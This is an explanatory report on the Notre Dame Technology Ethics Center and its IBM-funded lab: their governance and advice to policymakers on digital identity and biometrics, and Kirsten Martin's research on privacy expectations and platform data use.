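# The Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center: research and advice on AI governance and technology policy

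## What the center is and how it presents itself to policymakers

The University of Notre Dame, a Catholic university in Indiana, set up the Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center (ND-TEC) in September 2019 for research and teaching on the ethical and policy questions that new technologies raise. The center was a network of affiliates who held jobs elsewhere in the university, in fields such as law, computer science, theology and business. It gave them a common name, a program of events and courses, and a point of contact for people outside the university. In 2020 the technology company IBM committed $20 million over ten years to an applied unit within the center, the Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab (the Lab). Since July 2024 the Lab has belonged to another Notre Dame body, the Institute for Ethics and the Common Good (ECG), and ND-TEC itself now has little public presence.

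### Founding and directors

Gibbons (2019), in *Technology Ethics Center*, reported that Notre Dame intended to add 15 faculty positions as it started the center, and that Sarah Mustillo, dean of the College of Arts and Letters, was leading the effort. The center had 16 affiliates in its first months, according to Saint-Denis in the student magazine article *Notre Dame Develops Technology Ethics Center*. It held its first public event on October 10, 2019, in Washington, D.C., where academics, company representatives and policy experts discussed deepfakes, synthetic images or videos that imitate real people. The center was also trying to arrange a project on wireless networks with the neighboring city of South Bend.

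Mark McKenna, a law professor who studies intellectual property and privacy, became the center's acting director in September 2019 and its founding director in June 2020 (NDWorks, *Law professor Mark McKenna named founding director*). Notre Dame and IBM launched the Lab on June 30, the day the center announced McKenna's appointment. Elizabeth Renieris became the Lab's founding director in January 2021.

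Kirsten Martin, a scholar of privacy and business ethics in Notre Dame's business school, succeeded McKenna as director on July 1, 2021 (Fox, 2021, *Kirsten Martin named director of Notre Dame’s Technology Ethics Center*). By then the center was developing a podcast and its staff was growing. In a letter written as director, Martin said the center had about 30 affiliates from over a dozen academic units, and described a new undergraduate minor and an online library of the affiliates' publications.

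### Three aims, and the Lab's audiences

ND-TEC had three aims: to support research across disciplines on how technology affects people, to help develop courses on technology ethics, and to work with industry, nonprofit organizations and government agencies on technology policy. The teaching aim led to the minor, which consisted of five courses: an introduction to technology ethics, a seminar on a current issue and three electives. The policy aim was less specific. McKenna hoped that the center would be "a convener of conversations among different constituencies", a role it could fill without taking a side.

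The Lab had a more practical brief. At its launch, Gibbons (2020), in *Notre Dame, IBM launch Tech Ethics Lab to tackle the ethical implications*, reported that it would conduct applied research and promote models for the ethical use of technology in business and government. Martin, in Fox's article, called it the center's "applied research arm". On its Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab's *Work* page, the Lab named three primary audiences:

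- companies and other organizations that build or use AI
- lawmakers and policymakers who write the rules for new technologies
- academics whose theories the other two groups could build on

It also hoped to support students, investors and civil society organizations that hold companies and governments to their commitments. Policymakers were a primary audience, while these groups, which scrutinize policymakers and companies like IBM, were secondary.

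### IBM's money and IBM's seats

IBM pays for the Lab and shares control of it with Notre Dame, with each holding half the seats on the steering committee that governs it. The Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab's *2025-2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists IBM's three members as the company's controller, the chief operating officer of IBM Research and a co-chair of IBM's AI Ethics Board. Notre Dame's three are Meghan Sullivan, the philosopher who directs ECG, and two university vice presidents. An earlier roster on the Lab's *People* page shows the same even split, with a co-chair from each side. Megan McDermott of Notre Dame and Sara Berger of IBM run the Lab day to day as co-directors.

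This arrangement raises a concern because IBM sells AI products and services, so rules on AI that the Lab hopes to influence may bind the company that funds it. If the steering committee decides by majority, neither side can carry a decision alone, which would give both IBM and Notre Dame an effective veto over the Lab's direction. The likelier danger is that the Lab would favor some questions over others, rather than that IBM would falsify a finding. An industry partner would be much more comfortable with research on how a company can govern its own AI than with research on whether a legislature should forbid one of that company's products.

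There is some evidence that the Lab is oriented toward business. In October 2025 it held a conference called Raise the Bar at IBM's offices in Manhattan for nearly 200 leaders from business, technology and academia. One theme the Lab drew from it was that "ethics must earn their keep", meaning that ethical review lasts in a company when it has a clear link to business value. A company would welcome that message, though this does not prove that IBM chose it. But the Lab also helped pay for a Pulitzer Center program that trained nearly 3,000 journalists to report critically on AI, which does not obviously protect a technology company.

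The Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab justifies the partnership by the expertise each side brings. Its *About Us* page presents IBM's technical knowledge and Notre Dame's strength in philosophy and ethics as complementary, and the goal as practical methods that organizations can adopt. In their letter introducing the annual report, Berger and McDermott argued that "no single discipline, sector, or perspective has all the answers". The argument has some merit, since researchers who never see how a company builds a system may propose safeguards that no engineer could apply, and such access is hard to get from outside. But this is a reason to work with IBM, not a reason for the funder to also hold half of the governing committee.

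The *About Us* page also gives public trust as a motive, in the company's voice: "Industry must prove to the world that we can be responsible". The Lab was partly industry's response to the prospect of losing the public's confidence.

IBM made its commitment to the Lab, so none of this automatically extends to ND-TEC's affiliates. A law or theology professor, for example, did not become an IBM grantee by joining the center.

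### How a university center reaches policymakers

A university center has no formal power over policy, so it relies on a few indirect channels. The most visible is testimony, where a congressional committee invites a witness to submit a written statement and then answer members' questions. Renieris testified on digital identity, the electronic records and credentials that show who someone is in a transaction.

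A second channel is the request for information (RFI), a public call for evidence from a government agency. An agency usually issues an RFI before it drafts a policy, while it is still working out what the problem is. Anyone may respond, including companies, advocacy groups and private citizens, so a response has no official standing, and its influence depends on whether the agency's staff find it useful. Notre Dame had a chance to respond when the White House issued an RFI on biometrics (measurements of the body or behavior, such as face, voice or gait).

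Scholarship is slower, and an article like those Martin has published on what people expect of online privacy may reach a regulator years later, through a citation in a report or a conversation with a staff member. Meetings work more quickly, but their influence is harder to trace. One like the 2019 meeting on deepfakes may change what an official thinks without leaving any record. Finally, reporters call professors for comment. A quotation in the press reaches more people than a journal article but has room for only a sentence or two of the argument.

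In all of these channels, a statement is a position of the center only if someone with the authority to speak for the center makes it in the center's name. Most of what affiliates say and write does not meet that test. The center's *Affiliated Faculty* page includes a law professor, a chemist, a theologian, several computer scientists and a retired Air Force major general. Their departments and schools employ them, and they are free to publish without the center's permission. There is no reason to expect them to agree about, say, facial recognition or autonomous weapons. The center introduced its online library as a collection of the affiliates' own work in technology ethics, and including an article there does not mean the center endorses it.

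It is harder to tell whether a director is speaking for the institution. When the head of a center or lab testifies, the title appears next to the name, often only to identify the witness, but a listener may reasonably assume that the institution endorses the testimony. Readers can check the document for who signed it, on whose behalf, and whether it includes a disclaimer that the views are personal.

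### From developing policy to influencing practices

Notre Dame's description of this policy work changed between 2019 and 2021. In 2019 the university planned for the center to bring together leaders from industry, nonprofits and government "to develop and apply ethical and legal frameworks". In June 2020 the center wanted to engage with the same groups "in order to develop technology policy". By May 2021 it aimed to collaborate with them "on the development of technology policy". The 2020 wording could suggest that the center would produce policy itself, while the 2021 wording presents it as one participant among several. The difference is slight and may only reflect an editor's preference.

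The Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab used bolder terms. In July 2024 Notre Dame credited it with promoting "policy leadership" in AI and other areas of technology ethics. This wording was already on the Lab's *Mission* page before the move to ECG, when the Lab was still part of ND-TEC. On that page the Lab also sought to inform "technology-related laws, policies, and governance" and to steer technology toward "more equity and justice".

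In its 2026 mission statement, the Lab offers "thought leadership" and aims to "influence policies and practices for responsible innovation and governance". The statement no longer mentions "laws", and it replaces the reference to equity and justice with "ethical and human-centered" design. Adding "practices" also broadens the Lab's aim, because a company can change its practices without government involvement. This fits a Lab whose main annual event is for large enterprises.

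The Lab now describes its influence on policy in more general terms, and alongside its influence on companies. This change in wording may not mean much, because the earlier statements describe ND-TEC and the later ones describe the Lab, which had a narrower job from the beginning. The old and new wordings also overlapped. Walton's *Megan McDermott joins ND–IBM Tech Ethics Lab as new Notre Dame director* still used "policy leadership", and so did ECG's home page as late as March 2026.

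### What became of ND-TEC

Meghan Sullivan is the last person known to have led the center. In November 2023, Garry reported in *ND-TEC and Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab announce new leadership* that Sullivan had become acting director, replacing Martin. Nuno Moniz, a computer scientist, would manage the Lab and report to her. The center still had about 30 faculty members at the time.

Sullivan, who had most recently led ND-TEC, was also director of the Notre Dame Institute for Advanced Study, which had supported research fellows since 2008. On July 25, 2024, the university announced that this institute had become ECG, with Sullivan in charge, and that the Lab, ND-TEC's best-funded part, would "now be a key element" of it. ND-TEC does not appear in the announcement, and the university did not explain what would happen to the rest of the center.

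ND-TEC appears little in later sources. ECG's website hosts some of its news items from 2022 and 2023. ECG's *Meghan Sullivan* page describes the institute as home to the Lab and a center for virtue ethics, but doesn't mention ND-TEC. The Lab's 2025–26 annual report includes a history of the Lab that also omits ND-TEC. The latest semester listed on ND-TEC's *Technology Ethics Minor* page is fall 2023. The minor was not in the University of Notre Dame's *Catalog A-Z Index* in April 2026 or in the university's directory of minors that August, though the university had not yet updated the directory for the new academic year.

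All of this is consistent with the center no longer operating under its own name, but it does not prove a formal closure, and Notre Dame does not appear to have announced one. The affiliates did not need the center to continue their research. Martin left Notre Dame and became dean of the Heinz College of Information Systems and Public Policy at Carnegie Mellon University on July 1, 2025, according to Carnegie Mellon's *Kirsten Martin Appointed the H. John Heinz III Dean*.

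### A different audience

ECG's best-known work on AI is now DELTA, a framework that Sullivan launched in September 2025. The letters stand for dignity, embodiment, love, transcendence and agency. The principles come from Christian tradition, but ECG intends them to be accessible to people of any faith. In December 2025 the Lilly Endowment gave ECG $50.8 million to build a network around the framework. The Notre Dame Ethics Initiative's *2025 Year-End Update* (2025) records this as the largest grant Notre Dame has received from a private foundation. It is about two and a half times what IBM committed to the Lab.

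ECG presents itself very differently from ND-TEC. "This is not a tech project", it says on the home page for DELTA, the University of Notre Dame's *What does it mean to be human in an age of AI?* page. The project is about "human formation", roughly the shaping of character and judgment. ECG treats safety, privacy, data security and transparency as "the basics", and wants to go deeper. But those basics are much of what a legislator or regulator can act on, and privacy was central to what ND-TEC's people offered to government.

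The intended audience has changed accordingly, from the industry, nonprofits and government agencies that ND-TEC named to the scholars, faith leaders, technologists, teachers, journalists, parents and young people DELTA is for. The Observer's *University receives $50.8 million grant for AI ethics* (2026) reported that the grant will pay for work in education, pastoral ministry and public engagement, and for regional hubs in Silicon Valley and the Northeast. Julia French, who manages the grant, said of AI to the student newspaper that there was "not much that we can do to mitigate its rollout", and that the project would focus on who people will be when they choose whether and how to use it. A center that hoped to develop technology policy had to assume the opposite, that public decisions can change how a technology spreads.

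Some of ECG's work still involves government. Yong Suk Lee, an ECG program chair who studies technology and labor, hosted a workshop on AI and labor policy in Washington in 2025. That May, Notre Dame also announced a meeting of government, industry and academic leaders on social media regulation.

DELTA may also have gained its own way to influence policy, through the Catholic Church. Heinzekehr's *Notre Dame faculty member appointed consultant to USCCB task force* reported that the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops announced on October 16, 2026, that Sullivan would be a consultant to its new task force on AI. The task force has eight bishops, supported by three lay consultants. Its remit includes promoting "policies and practices that protect human dignity", and its other concerns include workers, families and democratic institutions. Sullivan will advise the bishops, who will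 decide what to say to lawmakers.

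## Advice to Congress and the White House on digital identity and biometrics

While at Notre Dame, Elizabeth Renieris testified to a House task force about digital identity in July 2021. In January 2022, she and Yong Suk Lee answered the White House's request for information on biometrics. Both submissions raise the concern that companies that sell identity checks have a financial reason to want more of them.

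### The hearing and the witness

The House Financial Services Committee's Task Force on Artificial Intelligence met by video on July 16, 2021, to discuss how people could prove who they are online without giving up their privacy. Its chairman, Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, had just introduced a bill on the subject, the Improving Digital Identity Act. Renieris was one of five witnesses. Two others worked for companies that sell identity technology. Jeremy Grant spoke for the Better Identity Coalition, a group of firms from finance, health care, technology and other sectors, and the remaining witness came from Women in Identity, a nonprofit that wants identity systems to work for everyone.

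Renieris appeared as the Lab's founding director, but she wrote in *Testimony before the U.S. House of Representatives Committee on Financial Services* (2021) that the views were her own and not necessarily those of any organization she belonged to. She repeated this aloud at the hearing, so the testimony is not a position of the Lab or of ND-TEC.

Renieris was a data protection lawyer who had worked on cybersecurity policy at the Department of Homeland Security and had advised the World Bank and the European Commission. She also held fellowships at Harvard and Stanford. Hackers had stolen her personal information, along with that of more than 22 million other Americans, in a breach of the federal government's personnel office. She was writing *Beyond Data*, which MIT Press published in 2023, and drew on it for a central claim in her testimony, that keeping data private does not guarantee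 that people are protected.

### Verification, authentication and the AI check

Digital identity involves two tasks, verification and authentication. Verification links a person to an identity document or record, usually once, when the person opens an account. Authentication confirms, each time the person returns, that they are the person the service verified. A bank might verify a new customer from a passport and then authenticate them with a fingerprint at every login. Services usually ask for stronger authentication when more is at stake. A password may be enough for social media, while a benefits website may also send a code to the user's phone.

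Criminals exploit weaknesses in both authentication and verification. Attackers broke into Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel pipeline company, with a single compromised password, a failure of authentication. Thieves also took more than $63 billion from state unemployment insurance programs, largely by applying with stolen personal details, a failure of verification. Grant (2021), in *I Am Who I Say I Am*, told the task force that authentication was getting easier, because most new devices supported something better than a password, but that verification was getting harder. Many companies relied on questions that only the right person should be able to answer, and criminals had already stolen the answers.

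AI offers another way to verify someone remotely. Renieris described a typical check:

1. The person submits a photo of an identity document, such as a driver's license, and a live picture or video of their face.
2. A machine learning model extracts the data from the document and looks for tampering, such as a changed name or date of birth.
3. If the document appears genuine, the model compares the face on it with the live image.
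4. The person passes if the document is genuine and the faces match.

A mistake at either stage can shut someone out of a service, and Renieris noted that companies increasingly offer no in-person or paper alternative. Maxine Waters, who chaired the full committee, cited research in which face recognition falsely identified Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times more often than white ones. In this kind of check, a false match would let an impostor through, while a false rejection would lock out the right person. Some people cannot start the process. Louise Maynard-Atem of Women in Identity said in the House Committee on Financial Services' *I Am Who I Say I Am* (2021) that about 11 percent of US adults have no government-issued ID and about 18 percent do not use a smartphone.

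Renieris also raised concerns about the privacy of people who never take the check. Developers need millions of images of people's faces to train a matching model. The company that builds the model often sells it to another company, which may put its own brand on it. People whose faces went into the training data may have no dealings with either company and little idea of whom to hold responsible.

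Grant thought that AI was, on balance, making identity checks fairer. A bank that relies on credit reports may turn away young people and immigrants because they have little credit history, while an AI system can consider other evidence and approve more of them. He wanted independent laboratories to test these products and argued that a blanket ban would help criminals. His case rested mostly on his own impression of the industry, and he gave no figures on how many people had gained or lost access. He disclosed that he was advising the testing program he recommended.

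### From infrastructure to the liquor store

Renieris began by arguing that digital identity is becoming critical infrastructure, a system whose failure would seriously damage a country's security, economy or public health. Grant agreed, noting that the Department of Homeland Security had already put identity on its list of 55 critical national functions. If people cannot bank, see a doctor or claim benefits without a digital identity, whoever runs the system has a good deal of power over them. Apple and Google, whose software ran more than 99 percent of the world's smartphones, were both introducing digital wallets for identity documents.

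Her next premise concerned how private providers make money. When someone shows a driver's license to buy alcohol, the clerk looks at it and hands it back. The agency that issued the license receives no payment and never learns of the purchase. If the store instead pays a commercial vendor for each digital ID check, the vendor earns more when the store checks every customer, including those obviously over 21, and more still if the store starts asking for ID for other products. The vendor also has to count the checks to bill the store. If it does not keep its billing records separate from personal data, it may end up with a record of who bought alcohol, where and when.

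But the store has the opposite incentive, because every unnecessary check costs it money. Renieris gave no evidence that paying per check had led to more checks, and wrote only that such arrangements "could incentivize the overuse of identity systems". Her concern is more convincing if checks become so cheap and quick that the store barely notices the cost. She expected this, and gave contactless payments and palm scanning as examples of technologies that could create a need for identification where none had existed.

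For a single purchase, a digital check can reveal less than a plastic card. A physical driver's license shows the clerk a name, address and date of birth, while a digital credential can confirm that the buyer is over 21 without revealing any of these. Grant made this point with the example of ordering whiskey during the pandemic. David Kelts, whose company was piloting Utah's mobile driver's license, also described sharing less data as an improvement over physical cards.

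Renieris answered this kind of argument with her third premise, that keeping data secret does not by itself protect the people a system affects. In her experience, engineers treated privacy as a mathematical problem of hiding information, while lawyers also saw it as protection against interference in a person's life. An algorithm on a phone can manipulate the phone's owner even if no data ever leaves the device. A system that records gender only as male or female can exclude people even if it encrypts the answer securely. Renieris also thought that privacy features could backfire, because businesses may feel freer to ask for identification when the check seems harmless.

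People rarely have to identify themselves in their offline lives. Renieris feared a move from "identity as the exception to identity as the rule". Better encryption can limit what an identity check reveals, but it cannot determine whether there should be a check at all. Renieris argued that the rules should depend on the setting, an idea close to contextual integrity. For example, an airline has a reason to identify passengers on an international flight that a store does not have when it sells bread.

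She therefore wanted government to set standards, limit when organizations may require identification, and offer an alternative to commercial services. She made six recommendations to Congress:

1. Recognize that digital identity is becoming critical infrastructure.
2. Have the federal government lead on standards for safe, secure and trustworthy digital identity, with the Improving Digital Identity Act as a good first step.
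3. Make those standards address the particular problems of new technologies such as AI and blockchain.
4. Set limits on the use of identity systems, including when and why anyone can require ID.
5. Ensure a public option, similar to the electronic identity (eID) in Europe, without the commercial incentives of private schemes.
6. Keep digital identity from becoming another means of surveillance and control.

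The third recommendation reflects her strong objection to using blockchain, a shared record that many computers copy and nobody can easily change, for personal identity. Those qualities help in tracking goods through a supply chain, but data protection law generally favors collecting little information and deleting it when it is no longer needed. Victor Fredung, chief executive of the identity company Shufti Pro, was more hopeful that blockchain could let customers reuse a completed identity check, though he said this work was still at the prototype stage.

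The public option was not meant to be a national ID card. Renieris opposed any mandatory national scheme that relies on biometrics, and any single number used to identify a person at school, at work and in the hospital. She cited India's Aadhaar system as a warning because it let the government trace people across these settings.

### How much should government provide?

Grant also opposed a national ID card, and was even more enthusiastic about Foster's bill. He differed from Renieris mainly on how much of the system government should run. Under his proposal, a person would ask the agency that issued a document to confirm that certain details match its records. The Social Security Administration already offered banks a similar service, in which a bank submits a customer's name, date of birth and Social Security number, with the customer's consent, and receives a yes or no. Companies would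 build their own products on top of such services, and government would supply, in Grant's words, "only those elements to which it is uniquely suited".

The bill would have set up a White House task force to bring federal, state and local agencies together. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have written the standards, including protections for privacy and security. States would have received grants to develop digital licenses, and would have had to spend 10 percent of the money helping people who struggle to get an ID. Grant estimated that $2 billion could provide a mobile license to everyone in America who wanted one.

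His proposal would address some of Renieris's concerns about AI. If the motor vehicle agency can confirm that a license is genuine, a company has less need for an AI model's estimate. But companies would still sell the checks, and more reliable checks could become more popular. A public option would not solve this problem either, because stores would have even less reason to limit checks if the government offered them for free. So Renieris's fourth recommendation, to restrict when anyone can require ID, seems more important than her fifth.

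Anthony Gonzalez, the task force's senior Republican, asked Renieris what Congress should consider beyond the bill. She first raised a "red flag" about the bill's reliance on consumer consent. Grant's proposal also starts with a request from the individual, but that request means little if a landlord will not rent an apartment without it. Renieris suggested only that Congress reconsider the basis on which these systems handle personal data, and did not say what should replace consent.

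A public system would also create its own records. Sean Casten, an Illinois Democrat, asked whether a government digital ID should collect data about where and how people used it. Renieris said the purposes would have to be explicit from the beginning. The question is difficult because a government that runs the identity system may be better placed than any company to use it for surveillance.

### The answer to the White House on biometrics

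In October 2021 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public about biometrics. Its *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Public and Private Sector Uses* covered technologies that verify a person's identity, identify an unknown person, or infer something about a person, such as an emotional state. Respondents could address any or all of six topics: uses, scientific validation, security, harms, benefits and governance.

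*RFI Response* (Renieris and Lee, 2022) focuses on the uses and harms of biometric technology. Renieris was by then ND-TEC's director of policy. Benjamin Larsen, a doctoral fellow at Copenhagen Business School and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, contributed research on the uses. Uses in the United States included identity verification, contactless payment, employee monitoring, building access and law enforcement. In China, employers were using "smart" helmets, wristbands and uniforms to try to track workers' locations and emotions.

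Renieris and Lee repeated several concerns from the testimony, including harms to the people whose data trains identity systems and the financial incentive to create unnecessary checks. They also covered data privacy, cybersecurity and government surveillance, and argued that many uses of biometrics have a weak scientific basis. Inferring emotions is one example. Other respondents told OSTP that emotional states have no reliable or universal relationship with observable biological activity, so even accurate measurements from a worker's helmet may lead to wrong conclusions about the worker's mood.

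They ended by warning against looking only at face recognition. They wrote that other measurements of the body and behavior raised similar concerns and could end up "commercializing all of our interactions, whether as citizens, employees, or consumers". If a law restricts only face recognition, a company could switch to recognizing people by their voice or the way they walk.

It is less clear whose views the response represented than it was with the testimony. The University of Notre Dame described the response as the work of two faculty affiliates. But *Listening to the American People*, from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), lists it under "Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center" without naming either affiliate. Because one of the two was the center's director of policy, the response is closer to an institutional position than the testimony was. IBM sent OSTP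 a separate response under its own name.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *When is a Biometric No Longer a Biometric?* found that respondents were divided over what "biometric" should cover. Many academics and advocacy groups wanted rules for any technology that uses data from the body, while many in industry wanted to limit the term to technologies that identify people. MITRE (2022), a nonprofit that does research for the government, also favored the narrower definition, which most state privacy laws use.

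The industry essentially argued that taking biometric measurements is not the same as surveillance. A camera can detect a face in order to focus, and a store can count its customers, without identifying anyone. A blanket ban on biometrics could stop such uses along with the dangerous ones. Even companies that do identify people denied that this had to threaten civil liberties. Biometric Update's *Industry, civil society weigh in on biometrics policy* reported that Oosto, which sells face recognition for security, ranked six uses by sensitivity and asked for rules that fit each one.

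This is a good argument against banning every technology that measures the body, but it is much weaker when applied to the workplace uses that Renieris and Lee described. An employer who gives a worker a smart helmet already knows who the worker is, so it makes little difference that the helmet only infers emotions. The worker could still lose a promotion because of a bad reading.

ITIF (2022), a technology policy think tank, emphasized the benefits of biometrics, such as protecting children online, but accepted that some systems could discriminate or reveal people's preferences from involuntary movements. It recommended more independent public testing of the kind NIST already did. Testing could show whether an emotion detector works, but an employer's use of one that works might be more intrusive than use of one that doesn't. Renieris and Lee acknowledged that biometrics have benefits but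 did not address OSTP's separate topics on benefits or governance, so their response was more useful as a warning than as a plan for regulation.

### What happened to the proposals

The Improving Digital Identity Act of 2021 lapsed when the congressional term ended in January 2023, and a Senate version introduced later that year also lapsed. Digital ID has instead spread state by state. Arizona and California, for example, issue mobile driver's licenses that residents can keep in Apple's or Google's wallet, which is close to the arrangement that worried Renieris. The federal government's sign-in service, Login.gov, is for dealing with government agencies, not for opening a bank account or buying alcohol.

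The European Union has gone much further toward what Renieris recommended. A 2024 regulation requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is voluntary and free for individuals. Businesses that want to use it must register, say what data they intend to request, and accept pseudonyms unless the law requires them to identify the person. These provisions resemble the limits in her fourth recommendation. The European Commission proposed the wallet in June 2021, a month before the hearing, so her testimony cannot have prompted the plan.

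The biometrics response was part of the public input for the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which OSTP published in October 2022. The Blueprint had no legal force but set out principles for automated systems, including protection from discrimination, control over personal data and access to a human alternative. OSTP credited the public with "a central role" in shaping the Blueprint, referring to public input as a whole, including panel discussions, listening sessions, private meetings and emails.

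The request for information alone drew 130 written responses, totaling more than 1,000 pages. Olszewski, Van Pay and colleagues (2022) summarized them for OSTP in *Synopsis of Responses to OSTP’s Request for Information*, counting 47 from industry, 38 from nonprofit and advocacy groups, and 26 from academia. Common themes included privacy, bias, security and the need for clear limits on where and when organizations can use biometrics. Renieris and Lee shared some of these concerns, but so did many others. Olszewski and colleagues deliberately did not cite individual submissions, so readers can't tell from the synopsis whether Renieris and Lee's response changed the Blueprint.

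In *Narratives in the nascent policy subsystem of AI biometrics*, Stewart, Mullins and Greitens (2025) credited the responses collectively with helping to shape the Blueprint and with leading to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. All three were assessing a process in which they had submitted a response. The Trump administration rescinded the executive order in January 2025.

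## Privacy expectations and the duties of online platforms

Renieris told Congress that keeping data secret does not by itself protect people. Kirsten Martin, ND-TEC's director from 2021 to 2023, has studied what people expect of a company that already has their data. She finds that people share information for a purpose and object when the company uses it for something else or passes it to someone with no part in that purpose.

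Martin did much of this research before she came to Notre Dame. Between May 2013 and February 2014, she surveyed 1,915 people about privacy on mobile devices. She was still at George Washington University when she wrote two articles that appeared in 2020, one on location data and one on whether people act on their privacy concerns. By that August she held a chair at Notre Dame's business school, where Roddel (2020) presented the location study as new research from Notre Dame. The National Science Foundation and the National Security Agency had helped pay for the study. At Notre Dame, Martin turned to how courts treat privacy in competition cases and to the predictions companies make about people.

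### Secrecy, notice and context

Martin works with contextual integrity, a theory that Helen Nissenbaum, now at Cornell Tech, developed. It holds that privacy is intact as long as information flows according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. As Martin and Nissenbaum (2020) explain in *What Is It About Location?*, a full description of such a norm has five parts:

- the type of information
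- the person it is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the conditions on which it passes, such as consent or a legal requirement

A change in any of these can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. Martin (2020) gives the example of health information in *Breaking the Privacy Paradox*. Customers expect an insurer to use it to decide prescription coverage, but do not expect a bank to use it to judge their finances.

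Two other views of privacy are more familiar. One equates privacy with secrecy, so information stops being private once someone else has it. The other relies on notice and consent, so anything a company discloses in its privacy policy is acceptable if the customer then uses the service.

The three views differ when a driver uses a phone app for directions and the app's owner sells the driver's location to a data broker, a company that buys and resells personal data. If privacy is secrecy, the sale does not affect it, because the driver had already revealed the location to the app and was on a public road. If privacy depends on notice, a sentence in the privacy policy about sharing data with partners could make the sale acceptable, even if the driver never read it. Under contextual integrity, the sale is a violation with or without that sentence, because the driver shared the location to get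 directions and the broker plays no part in providing them.

The app can still collect a lot of data. It could record every turn and even share the record with a company that predicts traffic, if this helps drivers get where they are going.

Norms can change for bad reasons. If every navigation app sold its users' locations for 20 years, drivers might come to expect it. Nissenbaum's theory includes a further step for such cases, which is judging whether the established norm or the new practice is morally legitimate. Martin and Nissenbaum left that step out of their surveys, so the results show what people consider acceptable but not whether they are right.

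### What people think of location tracking

The location study was a factorial vignette survey, in which each person rates many short scenarios whose details a computer picks at random. In one scenario, an employer gets location data from a mapping app and uses it to figure out whether someone was at a liquor store and has a drinking problem. People rated how acceptable this was on a slider from "Definitely Not OK" (−100) to "Definitely OK" (+100). The researchers estimated how many points each detail added or took away. People didn't have to explain what mattered to them, and because several details changed at once, it was harder to pick the answer that looked most ethical.

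The main study used a nationally representative US panel. Martin and Nissenbaum dropped people who hardly ever moved the slider or almost always pushed it to one end, leaving 1,398 people who had each rated 30 scenarios. The first group's scenarios named who received the data, how they got it and what place they were checking for. The second group's scenarios added how long the tracking lasted, from a few minutes to a year, and the third group's also added what the recipient would infer about the person. The average rating fell from −29 in the first group to −36 in the second and −46 in the third.

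The recipient mattered most. A commercial service such as Yelp averaged about −47 in both the first and third groups. The table shows how many points higher or lower other recipients scored.

| Recipient | First group (place only) | Third group (place, duration and inference) |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | +46 | +10 |
| City emergency service | +42 | +4 |
| Family member | +34 | +19 |
| Employer | −3 | −1 |
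| Data broker | +1 | −1 |

The FBI lost most of its advantage when people read what it might learn. The source of the data, such as a phone signal, a fitness app or a street camera, changed ratings by about 10 points at most. The first group rated checking whether someone had been at a voting site 14 points worse than checking whether they had been at a restaurant. The second group rated longer tracking lower, but this effect almost disappeared in the third. Martin and Nissenbaum conclude that people dislike long tracking mainly because of what it can reveal. Precision mattered little in a pilot study, where people rated collecting a street address only about 6 points better than collecting GPS coordinates.

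Martin and Nissenbaum emphasize how much people dislike data brokers, but people disliked services like Yelp just as much, so they seem to object to companies tracking them in general. The study had no scenario in which a company used someone's location to provide a service they had asked for, such as directions. It therefore supports the claim that people object to the sale in the navigation example, but doesn't test whether they accept the original use.

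The main implication for regulators is that rules should limit who can get and use location data after it is collected. Martin and Nissenbaum thought US regulation concentrated too much on notice and consent at collection. A rule about one technology is also easy to get around. For example, Google admitted that it had worked out Android users' locations from nearby cell towers even when they had turned location services off. In Europe, a company that relies on its "legitimate interests" to process personal data has to consider what people reasonably expect, and surveys like this one could provide evidence of those expectations. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has begun to police how companies handle location data.

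In the study, people judged the same tracking more harshly when they knew which place it would reveal. This implies that a company that wants meaningful permission should say what it plans to find out, rather than only asking to collect "location."

### What people say and what they do

A common objection to this kind of research is the "privacy paradox", in which people tell researchers they care about privacy but then hand over their data for a free app. Martin and Nissenbaum (2016) noted in *Measuring Privacy* that supporters of looser privacy rules often make this point.

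Martin replied that there is a paradox only if sharing data means giving up privacy, either entirely or in exchange for some benefit. Someone who shares data and expects the company to respect certain limits is not inconsistent. She tested this with four more vignette surveys, each with about 400 people, who rated how much they trusted various websites. In one survey, selling data to a tracking company reduced trust by 49 points on the same 200-point scale. Using the data to offer discounts, tailor services or improve the website raised trust by only 6 to 8 points compared with using it for targeted ads.

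In another survey, trust fell by 48 points when an outsider exploited a flaw to download user records, about as much as it fell after a sale. When a further group read scenarios that could include both, the hack lowered trust slightly more, by 37 points compared with 31 for the sale. Removing users' names from the data and using it to improve the service raised trust by 9 points. This supports the other half of contextual integrity, that people accept uses that serve the purpose for which they shared their data. Every scenario said that the website "silently collects" information. That wording may have lowered trust overall, but it can't explain the differences between scenarios.

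These results are ratings, and people may use a website they say they don't trust, so Martin ran an experiment with real money. Each participant received 30 cents and could keep it or pass it to a computer program that represented a website. If they passed it, the 30 cents became 90, which the website could keep or split evenly with the participant. Participants knew whether the website showed ads without tracking its users, sold its users' data through an ad network, or had recently been hacked.

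In the first of four rounds, 73 percent passed the money to the website that did not track its users, compared with 64 percent for each of the other two. By the last round, the figures were 81 percent and 78 percent. This is evidence that privacy affects behavior, but the effect was small, and most people trusted the tracking website with their money. They also weren't risking their own data, because the website was selling other people's. Martin's argument about what sharing means is stronger than the experiment. Using an app does not show that someone approves of everything its owner does with the data, especially when they cannot see what the owner is doing.

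### The honeypot problem

Martin (2023), in *Platforms, Privacy, and the Honeypot Problem*, applies this account to companies that own several businesses. Her argument has three steps:

1. A platform matches people with each other or with things they want, as eBay matches buyers and sellers. It does not set the prices of the goods, so it competes through its rules, including its rules on data.
2. If users cannot easily leave, the owner can change the rules to benefit itself at their expense. American Airlines once owned Sabre, a system that travel agents used to book flights, and Sabre put American's flights first in its search results.
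3. Privacy rules can work in the same way. The owner offers an attractive service, perhaps at a loss, and then uses the data it collects in a more profitable business, such as advertising.

She calls such a service a honeypot, after the decoy computers that security experts use to attract hackers. Users can choose whether to join an email service, but they have little say in what happens in its owner's advertising business. Competition may not help much, because people cannot compare uses of their data that they don't know about.

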